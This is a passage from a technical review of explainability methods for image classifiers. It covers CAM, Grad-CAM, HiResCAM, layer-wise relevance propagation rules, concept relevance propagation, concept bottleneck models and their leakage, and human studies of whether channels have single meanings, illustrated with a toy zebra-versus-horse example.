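| Bottom right | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Mean | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 1.5 |

The zebra map is [[8, 2], [6, 4]], and its mean is the logit. To display the map, the program enlarges it to the size of the image. Subtracting the horse map gives [[12, 0], [4, −2]], which shows how much each cell favours zebra over horse. The top-right cell, which contains only grass, has a value of 0, while the bottom-right cell, which contains a leg and some grass, favours horse.

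Maps for different classes can differ in real networks too. In one photograph, Zhou and colleagues found that the map for "dome" marked the round upper part of a building and the map for "palace" the flat lower part. They also used the maps to locate objects, by drawing a box around the largest connected region above 20 percent of the map's maximum. With five guesses per image and a hand-made rule for choosing boxes, their GoogLeNet got the class or the box wrong in 37.1 percent of test images, compared with 34.2 percent for an AlexNet trained on human-drawn boxes and 26.7 percent for a GoogLeNet trained on boxes. This is impressive for a network trained without boxes, but it is weak evidence of faithfulness, because a faithful map can fail the test. If a classifier recognised horses by a source tag, for example, a faithful map would mark the tag instead of the horse.

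CAM works only for networks with this kind of head. Zhou and colleagues had to remove the final layers of AlexNet, VGG and GoogLeNet, add a new head and train the networks further. This lowered accuracy by one or two percentage points in most cases. The maps therefore explain the altered networks rather than the original ones.

### Grad-CAM and HiResCAM

*Grad-CAM* (2016) removes this restriction by replacing the head's weights with gradients. For each channel, it averages the gradient of the logit over the grid to get a single weight *α*ₖ, then computes

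map = ReLU(Σₖ *α*ₖ*A*ₖ)

In the toy layer, the gradient of the zebra logit is 0.5 in every stripes cell, 0.25 in every legs cell and 0.125 in every grass cell. Averaging over each channel leaves these values unchanged, so the top-left cell gets 0.5 × 4 = 2 and the whole map is [[2, 0.5], [1.5, 1]]. This is the CAM divided by four, because average pooling divides each weight by the number of cells. After the usual rescaling to the range 0 to 1 for display, the two heatmaps are identical.

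In the map for the horse logit, the ReLU changes the −4 in the top-left cell to zero. The map therefore no longer shows the stripes as evidence against "horse", and its values no longer sum to a meaningful quantity.

Grad-CAM differs from CAM when the head weights positions unequally, for example when a fully connected layer gives each cell its own weight. Suppose such a head gives stripes a weight of 1 in the top row and −0.5 in the bottom row, perhaps because stripes near the ground often belong to a road crossing. The stripes grid is [[4, 0], [2, 0]], so stripes contribute 4 − 1 = 3 to the logit. Grad-CAM averages the four weights to 0.25 and returns [[1, 0], [0.5, 0]]. The bottom-left cell therefore appears to support "zebra", although it lowers the score.

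HiResCAM, introduced by Draelos and Carin, skips the averaging and multiplies each activation by its own gradient. In the example it gives [[4, 0], [−1, 0]], which adds up to 3. Draelos and Carin prove that if a network has only one fully connected layer after its last convolutional layer, the HiResCAM map at that convolutional layer adds up to the logit minus the bias. They also prove that CAM, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM give the same heatmap for heads that average each channel first.

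HiResCAM can run on other networks and at other layers, but the guarantee does not hold there. The guarantee is also limited to grid cells, and each cell depends on a patch of the image much larger than the area it covers in the enlarged map.

On photographs of everyday objects, Grad-CAM's maps were often bigger and rounder than HiResCAM's. For one picture, Grad-CAM's map suggested that the classifier had recognised a potted plant from the plant alone, but HiResCAM's also marked other parts of the scene. Most people would probably think the smoother map looks better, which is a reason to be wary of smoothness. In chest CT scans, Grad-CAM averages over depth as well as height and width, so a single weight covers the whole volume. *Explainable multiple abnormality classification of chest CT volumes* (2021) attributes Grad-CAM's misplaced highlights to this averaging.

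### Layer-wise relevance propagation

To get beyond the last layer, a method needs a rule for dividing a neuron's activation among its inputs. In *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) proposed treating the class score as a quantity called relevance and conserving it from layer to layer. Each neuron passes all the relevance it receives from the layer above to the neurons in the layer below.

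The basic rule divides relevance in proportion to contributions. If neuron *i* has activation *a*ᵢ and a weight of *w*ᵢⱼ to neuron *j*, it contributes *z*ᵢⱼ = *a*ᵢ*w*ᵢⱼ to *j*. With *z*ⱼ as the sum of all contributions to *j*, the relevance of *i* is

*R*ᵢ = Σⱼ (*z*ᵢⱼ / *z*ⱼ) *R*ⱼ

The fractions for each *j* add up to 1, so the total relevance stays the same. The calculation starts at the logit, before the softmax. In the toy layer, stripes contribute 3 to the logit of 5, and legs and grass contribute 1 each, so stripes receive 3/5 of the relevance, which is 3, and legs and grass receive 1 each. *Explaining the unique nature of individual gait patterns with deep learning* describes the method as generalising this way of explaining a linear model, where each input's contribution is its value times its weight.

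The next step is to trace the score back through the averaging. The stripes average of 1.5 comes from activations of 4 and 2, so those cells receive 2 and 1 of the 3 units. The legs channel adds 0.5 to each bottom cell, and the grass channel adds 0.5 to each cell on the right. Summing the channels gives [[2, 0.5], [1.5, 1]], the same map as Grad-CAM's. Unlike Grad-CAM, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) can continue from here to the pixels.

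### Rules for dividing relevance

Below the head, positive and negative contributions often nearly cancel. Suppose the top-left stripes activation is 4, the sum of 6 from an edge channel and −2 from a dot channel, and its relevance is 2. The basic rule gives the edge channel 3 and the dot channel −1. In a second image the contributions are 6 and −5.9, so the activation is only 0.1 and its relevance 0.05, but the basic rule gives the channels 3 and −2.95. A neuron that adds almost nothing to the logit therefore passes large amounts of relevance of both signs towards the pixels. If the dot channel's contribution changed from −5.9 to −6, the ReLU would output zero and both amounts would drop to zero. The other rules reduce this instability.

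- The epsilon rule adds a small number *ε* to the size of the denominator, so that dividing by a nearly zero sum no longer produces huge fractions. The added term absorbs some of the relevance.
- The gamma rule multiplies contributions from positive weights by 1 + *γ* before computing the fractions. This favours positive evidence without discarding the negative.
- The alpha-beta rule divides positive and negative contributions separately. It passes *α* times the relevance to the positive group and −*β* times the relevance to the negative group, with *α* − *β* = 1.

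| Rule | First image: edges | First image: dots | Second image: edges | Second image: dots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 3 | −1 | 3 | −2.95 |
| Epsilon, *ε* = 1 | 2.4 | −0.8 | 0.27 | −0.27 |
| Gamma, *γ* = 0.25 | 2.73 | −0.73 | 0.23 | −0.18 |
| Alpha-beta, *α* = 2, *β* = 1 | 4 | −2 | 0.10 | −0.05 |
| Alpha-beta, *α* = 1, *β* = 0 | 2 | 0 | 0.05 | 0 |

Every rule except the epsilon rule conserves relevance here. The epsilon rule passes on 1.6 of the 2 units in the first image and almost none of the 0.05 units in the second.

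Layers that do not compute a weighted sum need their own rules. At a max-pooling layer, programs usually send all the relevance to the largest activation. Some older networks contain a layer that divides each activation by a quantity that grows with its neighbours' activations. *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for Neural Networks with Local Renormalization Layers* (Binder, Montavon and colleagues, 2016) approximates this layer with a linear function around the actual activations. Because the neighbours reduce the neuron's output, they then receive relevance of the opposite sign, in proportion to the square of their activations.

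Practitioners commonly use different rules in different layers. For example, *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* applies the epsilon rule in the fully connected layer and the alpha-beta rule in the convolutional layers. The toy layer suggests a reason for this. Its horse logit of 1.5 is the sum of −1.5 from stripes, 2 from legs and 1 from grass. With *α* = 1 and *β* = 0, legs would receive 1, grass 0.5 and stripes nothing, which hides the main reason the classifier did not choose "horse". The signs of the contributions in the head help distinguish the classes, so it makes sense to keep them there. Lower layers have many more contributions that cancel each other, and a rule that limits this cancellation gives a more stable map.

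This is a reasonable compromise, but it makes an LRP heatmap depend on choices that the classifier does not determine. All the rules use the same activations and weights, and conservation alone is not enough to choose between them.

### Relevance as a flow

Gibaru and Nyiri (2026), in *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks*, state precisely what each rule assumes. They treat relevance as a flow through the network in which the amount entering each hidden neuron must equal the amount leaving it. Many flows satisfy this condition. To pick one, they choose a reference, which assigns each connection a number taken from the forward pass, and look for the flow whose proportions at each neuron match the reference's. They measure the mismatch by relative entropy, which is zero when the proportions are equal, and prove that exactly one flow satisfying the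 condition has zero mismatch.

The flow is the basic rule if the reference is the list of contributions *z*ᵢⱼ, and the alpha-beta rule with *α* = 1 and *β* = 0 if the reference keeps only the positive contributions. Choosing a rule therefore means choosing a reference, but Gibaru and Nyiri acknowledge that the theorem does not identify the right reference or guarantee a faithful result.

The analysis also shows that the usual alpha-beta rule fails when a neuron has no negative contributions, because no input can receive the −*β* share. In the toy layer, all three contributions to the zebra logit are positive, so with *α* = 2 and *β* = 1 the channels would receive 6, 2 and 2, a total of 10 from a logit of 5. Gibaru and Nyiri fix this by using the positive-only rule at such neurons.

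They then propose a new rule, Sinkhorn relevance propagation, which compares the flow with the reference connection by connection across the whole network. Suppose an input contributes 1 to each of two hidden neurons, which contribute 4 and 1 to an output of 5. The positive-only rule sends 4 units of relevance through the first neuron and 1 through the second. The new rule also takes into account the equal contributions in the earlier layer, and sends 3.33 and 1.67. Multiplying the first neuron's activation by 9 and dividing its outgoing weight by 9 leaves the network's function unchanged, but it changes the new rule's figure for that neuron from 3.33 to 4.29. The positive-only rule still gives 4. Because the new rule's explanation can change when the classifier's behaviour does not, it is hard to call faithful.

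Gibaru and Nyiri compared the rules on VGG-16, applying each one in every layer. The table gives their main measurements, except for the deletion tests. "Biases" are the constants that neurons add to their weighted sums, which also receive a share of the relevance. The last column shows how similarly the maps for the two highest-scoring classes rank the pixels, where 1 means the rankings are identical.

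| Rule | Logit left to biases | Negative share of map | Share of map on the animal | Agreement between top two classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 92% | 50% | 73.6% | 0.76 |
| Alpha-beta, *α* = 1, *β* = 0 | 16% | 0% | 81.6% | 1.00 |
| Alpha-beta, *α* = 2, *β* = 1, repaired | 32% | 20% | 85.5% | 1.00 |
| Sinkhorn | 9% | 0% | 64.2% | 1.00 |
| Random map | | | 57.7% | |

Two of these results weaken the case for LRP considerably. Under the basic rule, the pixels together account for only 8 percent of the logit. Conservation holds to within rounding error only because the biases, which a heatmap does not show, count as inputs. Under the other three rules, the maps for the predicted class and the runner-up rank the pixels identically, so they cannot show why the classifier preferred one class to the other. This supports keeping the signs in the head, although these experiments did not test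 mixtures of rules. Deletion tests have not settled the choice of rule either. The basic rule did little better than a random map here, whereas Binder and colleagues found that epsilon rules beat alpha-beta rules.

The Sinkhorn rule took 22 seconds per image, compared with 0.16 seconds for the positive-only rule. Since it also put less of its relevance on the animal, there is little practical reason to prefer it so far.

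### Following one channel at a time

A heatmap that highlights a bird's head does not show whether the classifier used the colour of the eye, its shape or a stripe beside it. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2023) address this with a small change to LRP in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*. Concept relevance propagation (CRP) sets the relevance of all but one channel in a chosen layer to zero, then propagates the remaining relevance back to the pixels. This produces a heatmap of that channel's contribution to the prediction.

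In the toy layer, the zebra logit divides into three maps:

- stripes: [[2, 0], [1, 0]], total 3
- legs: [[0, 0], [0.5, 0.5]], total 1
- grass: [[0, 0.5], [0, 0.5]], total 1

The separate maps add up to the earlier single map, [[2, 0.5], [1.5, 1]]. The bottom-right cell of the single map has a relevance of 1, and only the separate maps show that half of it comes from legs and half from grass.

Each map shows where a channel's evidence lies, but the user still has to find out what the channel stands for. Methods for naming channels usually rely on the images that activate a channel most. Achtibat and colleagues instead collect the images in which the channel has the highest relevance, which they call relevance maximisation. This leaves out images that activate the channel strongly without the channel affecting the prediction. It can also collect separate examples for each class, since the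 same channel may play a different role in different classes.

Achtibat and colleagues analyzed a photograph of a safe using a VGG-16 classifier trained on ImageNet. An ordinary LRP heatmap marked a horizontal band across the middle of the picture, where there was a watermark. They then ranked the channels of a late convolutional layer by their relevance within that band. The images that most strongly activated the top channels suggested that these channels detect white strokes of any kind. The images in which the channels were most relevant showed, more specifically, white strokes in written characters.

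The researchers then set the 20 most relevant channels to zero one after another and recorded the classifier's confidence. The channels had helped the prediction, but the classifier could recognise the safe without them. Next they looked for other classes in which one of these channels, number 361, had high relevance. Images of whistles, mops, screws, mosquito nets and can openers carried similar watermarks, some so faint that a person could easily miss them. The same channel contributed to "puma" through the animal's whiskers and to "spider web" through the web itself. Deleting it would therefore remove legitimate evidence for some classes as well as a shortcut for others.

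This is better evidence than a heatmap that looks convincing, because the researchers intervened on the channels and then used one of them to find the same flaw in other classes. But it is only one selected case, and it depends on treating a channel as a meaningful unit.

In another of their examples, four channels of a VGG-16 all respond to buttons and keys, and their activation grids partly resemble each other on the same image. For "remote control", the two channels for round buttons had positive relevance and the channel for keyboard layouts had negative relevance. For "laptop", the signs were reversed. The fourth channel mattered little to either class but was highly relevant to "typewriter keyboard". Someone who compared only activations might have merged the four as duplicates. A rule that passes on only positive contributions would also remove the contrast in sign.

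*LLEXICORP* (Kůr, Bajger and colleagues, 2025) uses GPT-4o to name the patterns that channels respond to and to write the explanation. GPT-4o receives example images for each of the most relevant channels and names their common pattern. It then relates the pattern to the highlighted part of the image and to the predicted class, and summarises the results. For a photograph classified as an American chameleon, the summary attributes 40.62 percent to "lizards", 21.35 percent to elongated shapes, 21.29 percent to green leaves or stems, 8.60 percent to scaly texture and 8.14 percent to circular holes, which it matches to the lizard's eye. These percentages add up to 100, so they are shares of the five selected channels' relevance, but a reader could easily mistake them for shares of the whole prediction.

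The language model, GPT-4o, can also supply connections that the classifier may not have made. One channel relevant to "cheeseburger" had examples of matchsticks and other wooden sticks, and its heatmap covered some French fries. GPT-4o's explanation was that fries resemble sticks and often accompany cheeseburgers. The classifier may have learned this association, but GPT-4o could have produced the explanation from general information about cheeseburgers. The prompt allows GPT-4o to answer that a concept is unrelated to the prediction, but this helps only if it gives that answer even when it could generate a plausible story.

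### Linking concepts between layers

CRP can also trace a channel's relevance to the channels below it. For a picture of a bee-eater, Achtibat and colleagues decomposed a channel they called "animal on branch" into lower channels for horizontal wood and colourful feathers, among others. These links apply only to this image and come from the contributions the network computed for it.

In *ConceptFlow*, Mu, Dou and colleagues (2025) look for links that hold across many images. They make a picture of the pattern each filter has learned, overlay it on the input and run the result through the network. An attention module then scores the relevance of each concept on a fixed list, giving every filter a set of concept scores for every image. For two filters in neighbouring layers, the method computes a matrix of rank correlations between each concept's scores at the first filter and each concept's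 scores at the second. It takes absolute values and scales each row to add up to 1. Mu and colleagues read the entries as probabilities that one concept turns into another.

They tested this on two small tasks: deciding whether a handwritten digit is odd or even, with 21 concepts, and whether an animal is a carnivore or a herbivore, with 49. For the digit 7, the strongest links led from "vertical stroke" and "curve" to "cornered shape" and from there to "digit 7". This is a sensible account of how a network might recognise a 7, but a correlation between scores does not show that one filter passes anything to the other, since both may respond to the same thing in the image. Because the method uses absolute values, a concept that suppresses another also gets the same link as one that supports it.

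Mu and colleagues therefore also deleted connections between filters. In the digit network, removing nearly 30 percent of the connections, all on concept pathways, cut accuracy from 99.6 percent to about 50 percent, no better than guessing. When they removed nearly 95 percent of the connections outside those pathways, accuracy was still around 60 percent. So the method does identify connections that matter, though it may do so by finding the most active filters, whose loss would lower accuracy whatever concepts they carried.

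The animal result is harder to interpret. Removing concept pathways lowered accuracy to as little as 40 percent, which is worse than guessing, and Mu and colleagues conclude that the removal disrupted the network's semantic structure. But the classes are split 60 to 40, so a broken network that gave the less common answer to every image would also score 40 percent. ConceptFlow also replaces the classifier's usual head with an attention module that must be trained together with the network, so unlike LRP and CRP, it cannot explain an already trained classifier without altering it.

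## The view that the explanation should be built into the classifier

### Rudin's argument and the reply to it

The methods so far all explain an already trained classifier. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that this is the wrong approach for decisions about health or liberty, and that people should instead use models whose reasoning is open by design.

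Rudin claims that post hoc explanations "must be wrong". An explanation that matched the model everywhere would be the model, and nobody would need the original. One that agrees with the model 90 percent of the time is wrong in one case out of ten, and the user can't tell which. Even an explanation that reproduces the model's outputs can use different features. Suppose a model predicts reoffending from age and criminal history, both of which correlate with race. A rule based on race could imitate it fairly well even though the model never uses race. Rudin also objects that heatmaps show which part of an image a network uses but not how the network uses it. For one photograph of a dog, the heatmaps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look essentially the same.

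Rudin disputes the usual defence of opaque models, that they are more accurate, because simple models often do equally well on tables of meaningful measurements. A list of three rules about age, sex and past offences predicted reoffending about as accurately as COMPAS, a commercial tool with more than 130 inputs. Rudin also suspects that most datasets allow many models of nearly equal accuracy, and that a large set of them probably includes one that people can understand. Finding that model may be hard. For images, Rudin accepts that deep networks have a major advantage and proposes building an interpretable stage into them.

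*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) replies that an explanation can help without replicating the computation. Scientists learn from idealised models that are literally false, and doctors rely on colleagues' explanations that often don't match how those colleagues reached their judgement. This is a good reason to study whether explanations help doctors, but it does not show that the explanations are faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg's example of random highlighted words showed that false explanations can improve performance too.

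A better answer to the claim that explanations must be wrong is that an explanation can leave something out without being false. "Stripes contribute 3 of the 5 units of the zebra logit" is exactly true of the toy layer, although it omits everything that produced the stripes channel. Rudin's argument works best against a separate model trained to imitate a classifier's outputs. Methods that use the classifier's own weights and activations can produce statements that are partial but true, though their truth still has to be shown.

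### Prototype networks and B-cos networks

Rudin's example for images is a prototype network, designed by Chen, Li, Rudin and colleagues. During training, a layer near the end of the network selects parts of training images as prototypes for each class, such as the head or the feathers of a blue jay. For a new image, the network measures how closely some part of it resembles each prototype, multiplies each similarity by a learned weight and adds the results to get a score for each class. A head with a similarity of 0.9 and a weight of 2 adds 1.8 to the class score. The explanation lists these terms, so it always matches the last step of the computation. Rudin reports that such networks are about as accurate as the ones they were derived from.

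The network computes similarity by comparing activations from deep layers, so a reader cannot tell from a value of 0.9 whether two heads match in colour, shape or texture. The match may also depend on parts of the image outside the highlighted patch, as with heatmaps made from deep layers.

B-cos networks, which Böhle, Fritz and Schiele introduced in 2022, constrain every layer instead of adding one at the end. Each unit scales its weights *w* to length 1 and computes

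output = (*w*·*x*) × |cos(*x*, *w*)|^(*B* − 1)

where cos(*x*, *w*) is the cosine of the angle between the inputs and the weights, and *B* is greater than 1. Take *B* = 2 and weights of (0.6, 0.8). Inputs of (3, 4) point in the same direction as the weights, so the cosine is 1 and the output is 5. Inputs of (5, 0) have the same length but a cosine of 0.6. An ordinary weighted sum would give 3, and the B-cos unit gives 1.8. Because the unit penalises a poor match, training pushes the weights towards patterns that occur in the images, which makes the resulting heatmaps clearer than ordinary gradients.

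For any one image the cosine is a fixed number, so the unit acts as a weighted sum of its inputs. For the input (5, 0), its effective weights are 0.36 and 0.48. Multiplying the effective weights through all the layers gives a single weight for each pixel value, and the pixels' contributions add up to the logit, apart from any fixed constant. Layer-wise relevance propagation can attribute most of the logit to the biases instead of the pixels.

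This guarantee covers only the image at hand, because the effective weights change with the input. If the second input rises from 0 to 1, the old weights give an output of 2.28, but the unit's actual output is 2.83. The explanation is also a heatmap, so Rudin's complaint still applies. The user learns which pixels counted but has to guess what pattern they formed.

### Concept bottleneck models

Concept bottleneck models supply the missing names. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, write the prediction as

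*ŷ* = *f*(*g*(*x*))

where *g* turns the image *x* into a score for each named concept and *f* turns those scores into a class. The classifier can use the image only through the scores. To convert an ordinary network, one resizes a layer to have one unit per concept and trains it on images that people have labelled with both concepts and classes. Koh and colleagues compare three ways of doing this:

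- Independent training fits *g* to predict the concepts and separately fits *f* to predict the class from the true concept labels.
- Sequential training fits *g* first, then fits *f* to the scores that *g* produces.
- Joint training fits both at once by minimising the class error plus *λ* times the concept errors. A small *λ* lets the network bend the concepts to improve its classifications.

A person can correct a concept's score and rerun *f* without retraining. Suppose the zebra logit is 3 × stripes + 1 × mane and the horse logit is −1 × stripes + 2 × mane. In a dark photograph of a zebra, *g* gives stripes 0.2 and mane 0.9, so the logits are 1.5 for zebra and 1.6 for horse. If a user who can see the stripes sets the stripes score to 1, the logits become 3.9 and 0.8, and the label changes to zebra.

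Koh and colleagues tested the design on knee X-rays, with ten concepts such as bone spurs, and on photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 attributes such as wing colour. The X-ray column gives the root mean square error on a severity scale from 0 to 3.

| Training | X-ray error | Birds misclassified | Bird attributes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% | 3.4% |
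| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Standard network | 0.441 | 17.5% | 9.3% (linear probe) |

The bottleneck did not worsen performance on the X-rays, but it lowered accuracy on the birds by 2 to 7 percentage points. Correcting just two concepts reduced the X-ray error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. The independent model did best with all ten corrected, because its *f* had learned from true concept values. But correction slightly increased the errors of a joint model with a very small *λ*, because its scores no longer represented the concepts they were named after.

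The results for correcting attributes on bird images are optimistic, because Koh and colleagues gave every bird of a species the same attributes, by majority vote, so each corrected attribute also carried information about the species. Their test with changed backgrounds is more convincing. They gave each species its own kind of background in training and shuffled the backgrounds for the test. The standard network then misclassified 62.7 percent of the birds, while the bottleneck models misclassified between 48 and 50 percent. Many species share each attribute, so each attribute had appeared against many backgrounds in training.

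The design makes only the last stage transparent. *g* is still an ordinary deep network, and why it reports a bone spur is as hard to explain as before. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (Sinha and Zhang, 2025) describes a study in which bottleneck models still gave values for concepts after the researchers had completely masked the corresponding parts of the image.

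### Concepts from language models

Labelling every training image with dozens of concepts is expensive. In *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023), Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues replace the human labellers with two existing models. They ask one of these, the language model GPT-3, for the most important features of each class, the things commonly seen around it and the broader categories it belongs to. They then delete concepts that are too long, too close to a class name, near-duplicates of others or absent from the training images.

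CLIP scores how well each remaining concept fits each training image. The program then trains a linear layer on top of a fixed network so that each unit's activations follow CLIP's scores for one concept across the images. It cubes the activations and scores before comparing them, to give strong matches more weight. After training, it drops any concept whose unit still doesn't match CLIP's scores. The ImageNet model has 4,505 concepts in total, but the final layer predicts each class from about 25 to 35 of them.

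| Model | Birds | Places365 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 76.7% | 48.6% | 76.1% |
| Standard network, sparse final layer | 76.0% | 38.5% | 74.4% |
| Label-free bottleneck | 74.3% | 43.7% | 72.0% |

*Language in a Bottle* (2022) describes LaBo, a related method that uses GPT-3 to write sentences about each class and fits a single linear layer to CLIP's features. Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, object that language models propose concepts no image can show, such as "loud music", and that the resulting scores often don't match the picture. They instead use Grounding DINO, a network that finds objects from a text description, to draw a box around each concept, and they discard concepts it never finds.

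The remaining loss of accuracy has since become small. *AnyBottle* (2026) needs no human concept labels and matches the accuracy of the opaque network it learns from on most of six datasets. It comes within two percentage points on a dog dataset and a skin-lesion dataset, and does better than the original on flowers. Lost accuracy is therefore a weaker objection to bottlenecks than it was in 2020. A more serious objection is that the scores may not measure the concepts they are named after.

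### Leakage

In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) trained a bottleneck model to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones using two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". They removed every 4 and 5 from the data, so the true value of both concepts was always "no" and a classifier that used only those values could do no better than 50 percent. They trained *g* on the concepts first, without reference to odd and even, but the model still classified 69 percent of the digits correctly.

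It could do so because the scores are probabilities. A 9 may look a little more like a 4 than a 0 does, so "is a 4" might be 0.03 for the 9 and 0.001 for the 0, and *f* can learn to use the difference. This is called leakage, which means that a concept's score carries information its name does not describe. Joint training makes it worse. In another test, the label depended equally on three independent yes-or-no concepts, but the bottleneck had units for only two. The true values of those two concepts allow an AUC of at most 0.875, but the jointly trained model reached 0.999, so the two scores must also have carried information about the third concept. A user who read the weights would overestimate how much the two named concepts matter.

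Mahinpei and colleagues found that the obvious repairs don't fully work:

- Rounding the scores to yes or no removes the small differences, but a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts can still capture much of the data.
- Spare units for unnamed concepts did not reliably pick up the missing concept, and the named units continued to carry it.
- Removing correlations between concepts leaves other kinds of dependence in place.

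They recommend having experts revise the concepts when unrounded scores predict the class much better than rounded ones, since that gap suggests the concept set is incomplete.

Later designs often leak more. Concept embedding models give each concept a list of numbers instead of a single score, which improves accuracy but leaves more room for other information. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) measures how much more a predicted concept reveals about the class than its true value does. The result was 0.052 for an ordinary bottleneck, 0.098 for an embedding model and 0.002 for an energy-based model. The energy-based model scored low only because it predicts the class from the image and not from its concepts, so a low leakage score does not show that a classifier uses its concepts.

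*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is necessary because real concept sets are almost always incomplete. It proposes controlling leakage with an extra training term, which penalises mistakes the model makes after someone sets all its concepts to their true values, so that *f* learns to respond to corrections. Espinosa Zarlenga trained a bird classifier this way, with 22 named concepts and 500 unnamed units. It classified 73 percent of images correctly, compared with 48 percent for an independent bottleneck with the same 22 concepts, and it also responded well to corrections. On average, 4.3 of the five largest weights for each class were on the same concepts as in the independent model.

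This is a good argument for using such models as tools that people can correct. They are less satisfactory as explanations, because the extra 25 percentage points come from information that no concept name describes. Espinosa Zarlenga struggles to see why anyone would choose the less accurate model. Someone might choose it for the high-stakes decisions that Rudin discusses, if the person affected is entitled to know the whole basis of the decision.

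### Accurate predictions from random concepts

If scores can carry information unrelated to their names, the names may not matter to accuracy. In the toy layer, where the averages are 1.5 for stripes, 1 for legs and 2 for grass, we can define three absurd concepts: "feathers" is stripes plus legs, "wheels" is legs plus grass, and "snow" is stripes plus grass. Their scores are 2.5, 3 and 3.5. Weights of 1.25, −0.25 and 0.75 on these scores give the original zebra logit of 5, and the same weights reproduce the original zebra logit for every other image.

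Srivastava and colleagues prove a general version. Let a layer have *d* channels, and let *k* concepts be random mixtures of them. The average squared error in reproducing a logit with weights *w* is at most

*λ*ₘₐₓ(1 − *k*/*d*)‖*w*‖²

for *k* below *d*, and zero from there on. Here *λ*ₘₐₓ is the largest variance of the activations in any direction. They therefore compare bottlenecks at a fixed number of effective concepts, meaning the average number of concepts with a nonzero weight for each class. With only five per class, random mixtures have little room to reconstruct the layer.

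*On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues, 2026) shows that far fewer than *d* random concepts can be enough, because activations tend to occupy only a small part of the available space. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, bottlenecks with meaningful concepts were only marginally more accurate than those with the same number of random ones. High accuracy is therefore almost no evidence that a bottleneck's concepts are faithful.

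To measure faithfulness separately, they used artificial images of single objects, such as a red striped square, for which they knew every concept. They checked the concept scores directly. Then, because a learned final layer can compensate for wrong concepts, they replaced it with a fixed rule that gives the right class whenever the concepts are right. Guessing among the 36 classes would be right about 3 percent of the time.

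| How the bottleneck learned its concepts | Concepts correct | Accuracy, learned layer | Accuracy, fixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images from the task itself | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Very different images of the same concepts | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| True labels with 25% random errors | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| Labels from CLIP | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| Labels from DINOv3 | 58% | 100% | 78% |
| Labels from Grounding DINO | 85% | 100% | 4% |

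The learned layer does not show when its concept labels were wrong. Random labelling errors did little harm because they cancel out over many images, but systematic ones, such as reporting a boat wherever there is water, make the bottleneck learn the wrong concept. Grounding DINO was trained on natural photographs and often missed concepts in these drawings, so it may do much better on ordinary images.

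Most real datasets lack true concept labels. For bottlenecks that learn concepts from a separate set of images, Schmalwasser and colleagues suggest training a classifier to tell that set from the task's images. The more easily the classifier succeeds, the less likely the concepts are to carry over. In their tests, this measure correlated at more than 0.9 with the actual errors. For labels from another model, they measure how strongly the labelling errors correlate with the network's activations. That test needs some true labels, and it is not sufficient alone, because Grounding DINO had the lowest average correlation of the three labelling models, yet its bottleneck did worst under the fixed rule.

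## Does a single channel have one meaning?

Explaining a classifier by naming its channels works only if each channel responds to one kind of thing and people can find out what that is. After long inspection, Olah's group concluded that the typical channel of InceptionV1 meets this standard, although some channels respond to unrelated things such as cats and cars. But pictures of what a channel responds to can look convincing without being informative, so other researchers have asked people to use them to predict how the channel will respond.

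### Predicting which photograph activates a channel

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better Than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested how well people could predict which images activate channels from many layers of InceptionV1. Participants saw nine reference images that strongly activate a channel and nine that activate it least. They then chose which of two new photographs, one from each end of the channel's activation range, would activate it strongly. The reference images were synthetic pictures made by activation maximisation in one condition and ordinary photographs in the other.

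With synthetic pictures, participants chose correctly 82 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50 percent. With photographs they reached 92 percent, and their correct answers were faster and more confident. Borowski and colleagues had included the photographs as a simple baseline and did not expect them to do better. When participants saw only one reference image, as in many publications, accuracy was 65 percent with a synthetic picture and 73 percent with a photograph.

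Some of the results support Olah's group. People who knew convolutional networks well did no better than people who did not, so reading a channel takes no special training. Participants also did about as well on randomly chosen channels as on channels selected for their clear pictures, which is evidence that published examples are not unusually easy.

The photographs may have had an advantage because the test images were photographs too. Borowski and colleagues reply that the pictures are meant to explain how channels respond to natural images. A more important limitation is that a channel with two meanings could pass this test. If the reference images show both cats and cars, a participant only has to notice that one of the two photographs contains a car. High accuracy therefore shows that people can recognise what strongly activates a channel, but not that the channel has only one meaning.

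### Covering part of the photograph

Synthetic pictures should have an advantage over photographs, because a photograph often shows several things together, while an optimised picture should contain only what activates the channel. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested this in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* They started with a photograph that strongly activates a channel and made two copies, each partly covered by a grey or coloured square. In one copy, the square was placed where it lowered the activation most, and in the other, where it lowered the activation least. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the channel more.

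Participants were right 68 percent of the time with synthetic pictures as references and 60 percent with no references. With the other three kinds of reference, they were right between 66 and 67 percent of the time: photographs, a mixture of photographs and synthetic pictures, and photographs blurred everywhere except in the most important patch. People can presumably beat chance without references because covering the main object usually matters more than covering the background. Synthetic pictures help a little, but this experiment provides no evidence that they isolate causes better than photographs do.

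### Larger and newer networks

InceptionV1 dates from 2014, and there are reasons to expect later networks to be easier to interpret. A network with more channels has less need to use one channel for several concepts. Networks trained on more images also make decisions more like people's, so they may rely on features that people recognise.

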